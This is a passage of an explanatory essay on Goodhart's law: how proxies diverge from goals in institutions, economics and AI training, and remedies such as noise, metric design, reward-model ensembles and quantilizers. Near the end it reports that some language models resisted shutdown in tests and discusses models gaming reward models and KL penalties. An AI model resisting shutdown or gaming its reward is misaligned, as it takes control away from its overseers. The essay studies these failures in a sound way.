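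The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less general than it looks. Biologists have to infer what a peahen's goal is, so they can explain away an apparent failure by naming a different goal. The theory is more convincing when someone has stated the goal in advance, as the officials in Hanoi had. John and colleagues also concede that nobody has rigorously tested their central hypothesis that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in more complex systems. Even if the pressure is universal, it does not always cause harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the harm depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

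### The comparison with overfitting

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reaches a similar conclusion from overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning. Developers want a model to do well on new examples but can train it only on old ones, so they use its performance on the old examples as a proxy. Performance on both improves at first, but if training continues, the model may keep improving on the old examples while getting worse on new ones.

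He illustrates this by fitting three models to the same ten data points. A model with 4 adjustable parameters is too simple to pass through every point, but it follows their general shape. A model with 10 parameters can pass through every point only by swinging wildly elsewhere, which makes its other predictions useless. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through every point and stays smooth. Overfitting is therefore worst when a model is just powerful enough to satisfy the proxy.

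Sohl-Dickstein suggests that institutions could borrow remedies from machine learning, such as adding noise. Suppose a college admits the 100 highest-ranked applicants. Moving from 101st to 100th decides whether an applicant gets in, so applicants will put a great deal into small improvements to their applications. He proposes a lottery in which an applicant's chance is proportional to 1/(rank + k), where k is the approximate number of top candidates. If k is 100, moving from 101st to 100th improves an applicant's chance by only half a per cent.

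The comparison has limits. A developer can set some examples aside before training and use them to see when the model starts getting worse, but a finance ministry has no second economy to test on. Banks and teachers also change their behaviour in response to targets, whereas training examples don't change in response to the model. The extra capacity that helped the largest model is a poor remedy for an institution, and Sohl-Dickstein himself thinks it would be a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

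### Designing better metrics

Manheim takes a more practical view and calls metric design "an engineering problem". He suggests that before introducing a metric, its designers imagine that it has already failed and work out how people gamed it. He also offers several ways to make gaming harder, each with a drawback.

| Method | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the metric secret | People can't aim at a number they don't know | They may not know what to work towards, and they can gradually infer the metric from who gets rewarded |
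| Randomise it | A trick pays off only some of the time | Rewards depend partly on luck, which seems unfair |
| Use several metrics | A trick that raises one may not raise the others | Each one can be gamed, and people may not know what to concentrate on |
| Choose the metric afterwards | Evaluators can discount results that look manipulated | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can favour friends |
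| Reward a threshold, not a maximum | Nobody gains by pushing the number further | People may stop trying once they reach it |

Testing 40 of a course's 100 skills, chosen at random each year, would stop teachers from raising scores by concentrating on the same 40. If pupils know 50 of the skills, their average score stays at 50% whichever 50 they know. But the random choice would typically move a school's score by about 6 percentage points from one year to the next, which is a lot if teachers' pay depends on it.

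Using several metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. Testing more subjects makes it harder to neglect any one of them, but it doesn't stop teachers from changing their pupils' answers, and it takes up more lesson time. Thresholds can also backfire. After regulators limited the hours airline crews could work, airlines scheduled crews as close to the limit as possible, and Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before.

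He also suggests using some metrics only to find problems, with no reward attached, though this can be hard to maintain. Britain, for example, introduced a phonics test to identify young children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way of grading their teachers and schools.

Manheim thinks some forms of the problem are unavoidable, and he does not promise a metric that nobody can exploit. He wants organisations to review their metrics routinely. His methods are valuable because they slow divergence and reduce what people gain from it, but they don't show that bad design is its only cause.

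### Micromanagement

Dan Davies, who writes about economics and management, blames divergence on the way people manage. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he argues that Goodhart's law applies only to indirect measures. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce the number of smallpox cases, that number remains a good measure of smallpox. Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he is unlikely to have opposed all targets.

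Following the British management theorist Stafford Beer, Davies thinks a manager should agree with a team on what it will produce and what resources it may use, then leave the method to the team. A manager who worries about Goodhart's law has probably started to monitor how the team does the work. Staff who game the numbers used to monitor them may be trying to work around the interference.

One reader replied that we can count only the smallpox cases that doctors detect or report, and a health service could reduce that count by testing fewer people. China's growth targets also challenge the argument. Beijing told local officials what to produce but left them largely free to decide how, and some of them invented output or built roads that nobody used. If Davies answered that GDP was never what Beijing really wanted, his advice would be to measure the real goal, but people mostly use proxies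 because they can't measure the real goal.

He accepts that very few managers can rely on completely trustworthy teams. He recommends that the rest use several overlapping measures, regularly retire and replace them, and respond to a bad reading by looking more closely rather than punishing anyone. Someone who expected every measure to fail eventually would give much the same advice.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do than about how long a good metric can last. The case studies suggest that this depends on whether anyone has a reason to influence the number. In Ireland, a new measure fixed most of the problem, but where pay, promotion or training depends on the number, it makes more sense to expect the replacement to diverge as well.

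### When the metric becomes the goal

In all of these cases, somebody still cares about the original goal. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people who stop caring about it. He uses the term "value capture" for what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and start basing their decisions on the simplified version.

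Suppose the woman with the step-counting wristband comes to want 10,000 steps a day for their own sake. The count is now her goal, so the two no longer diverge, and by her new standards walking on an injured foot is no longer a mistake.

Nguyen objects that the wearer has let the wristband's makers decide what health should mean in her own life. They chose a number that a wristband can measure and that suits millions of customers. People normally adjust their values as they learn what suits them, but she has less reason to do so once she accepts that number as the answer.

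In *The Score* (2026), C. Thi Nguyen asks why scores are so enjoyable in games and so often deadening at work. Games, like workplace metrics, give people simple, artificial goals, but players can choose a game, care intensely about winning for an evening and then stop. A researcher can't stop caring about citation counts as easily if universities use them to decide whom to hire.

Neth explains the harm of value capture as proxy failure, which accounts for the woman's injured foot if she still values her health. But if her values have changed, Neth's model has no true objective on which she is doing worse. The objection then has to be Nguyen's, that she adopted the new goal without working out whether it suited her.

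Coming to care about a measure instead of the original goal is not always bad. Someone who never exercised may be much better off for caring about steps. But other people may still depend on the original goal. For example, if a university department comes to care only about how many papers it publishes, its readers still need papers worth reading.

Value capture also makes other failures harder to notice. Manheim cites research on managers who forget that a measure only stands in for their strategy. Such managers have no reason to check whether the measure still matches the strategy. In another commentary on proxy failure, Fernández-Dols suggests that proxies for ideals such as justice survive because they give people an illusion of accomplishment.

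### Remedies for a proxy objective

People who maximise a proxy can try to limit the damage without finding a perfect replacement. Neth considers several ways of doing this and finds that they all depend on some knowledge of the true objective.

One is to keep changing the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, each new proxy covers the features where extra resources do the most good and the least. Finding these features means calculating how much the true objective gains from one more unit of resources spent on each. In the example where people care about happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*, within the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a unit of resources spent on happiness adds about

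1 / (2ˣ × ln 2)

and the formula for beauty is the same with *y* in place of *x*. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, a unit adds 0.09 if spent on happiness and 0.36 if spent on beauty. Moving a little from happiness to beauty therefore gains four times as much as it loses, and such moves stop paying when both are about 3.32.

But anyone who knew enough to do this calculation could maximise the true objective directly. With more than two features, the method also requires everything outside the current proxy to stay constant, which is hard to ensure for features that nobody can measure.

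Neth finds it more plausible to maximise a proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires people to know only whether the true objective is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, particularly if the effects are delayed. Suppose the optimiser in the same example starts with 3 of each feature and maximises happiness, so that the total goes from 6 to 6.58, 6, 5.17 and finally 4.25. Someone who sees each total immediately will stop at 6, no worse off than at the start, while someone who sees it one stage late will stop at 5.17.

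People also have to work out why things are getting worse. A natural disaster could lower welfare while pursuing the proxy was still helping, or good luck could hide the damage from pursuing it. Stopping an AI system also depends on the system allowing people to switch it off. Some language models have resisted being switched off in tests, although Neth notes that it is unclear how much of this was role-play.

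*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) presents a rule for stopping training earlier, before any harm can occur. Developers don't have to monitor the true objective during training, but they must supply an upper limit on how far the proxy departs from the true reward. If they set this limit cautiously, training may stop before it has achieved much.

Developers can also train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. If each of three models has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring a bad answer highly, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in a million. But developers usually train reward models on similar data. If people in the training data preferred longer answers, all three models may overrate length, and a long, bad answer that gets a high score from one will probably get a high score from the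 others.

Experiments fit this reasoning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Neth's objection is more basic: a set of proxies can still leave out something important that nobody knows how to measure. This also applies to the UN's dashboard of 31 indicators.

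Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed another approach in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary options, such as plans people might come up with, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, perhaps the top 1%, rather than choosing the option with the highest score.

No option then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer will choose a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000, even if all such plans score very well, whereas a system that maximised the score might choose one every time.

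When rewards have heavy tails, a model can get around a KL penalty by giving one-in-a-billion answers one time in a hundred. Quantilizing also prevents this, because a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would give such answers at most one time in ten million.

The guarantee weakens as more of the ordinary options are harmful. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 is disastrous, the limit on the chance of choosing a disastrous plan rises to one in ten. The guarantee also weakens when a system makes a series of choices. After two independent choices from the top 1%, a harmful combination can be 10,000 times as likely as it would be with two ordinary choices. If only one plan in a million is brilliant, the quantilizer will nearly always miss it. To choose a sensible fraction, developers need to know roughly how often ordinary options do serious harm, which again requires some knowledge of the true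 objective.

The remedies are still useful. They differ in how much people need to know to use them, and it is much easier to learn whether things are getting worse than to write down everything that matters. People can rely mostly on the proxy as long as they have some way of checking it.

### Planning for divergence

Someone who expects a proxy to diverge from the goal will decide in advance how hard to optimize it. An AI developer can limit how far training moves a model from the original, and an employer can keep bonuses small. John and colleagues note that economists have repeatedly concluded from their models that incentives should be weaker when people can distort the measure, and they think the risk of proxy failure explains why so many firms pay fixed wages. If the proxy would have kept tracking the goal, a limit gives up some of the gains, so limits make most sense where a failure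 would do serious harm or be hard to reverse.

The check needs to be independent of the people and systems under pressure. Schools have audit tests with no rewards attached, and governments do not usually let a central bank compile the figures for the inflation it has to control. A check also stops being independent if people use it to choose between candidates. A developer who trains 64 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the check has made the check another proxy objective. A second check that plays no part in the choice would show whether the chosen version is really better.

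It also helps to set a date for replacing the metric, because people who have done well under it will resist a change. Replacing it makes results harder to compare over time, though running both metrics for a while reduces the problem. The new metric may also start another round of the treadmill. John and colleagues point to drug regulation, where companies have repeatedly found ways around the rules and regulators have responded each time, yet medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

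Neth defends the same practice in AI research. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, sceptics often say that the test never measured real intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. He thinks moving them is often reasonable, because people learn what the test left out when a system passes it without general intelligence.
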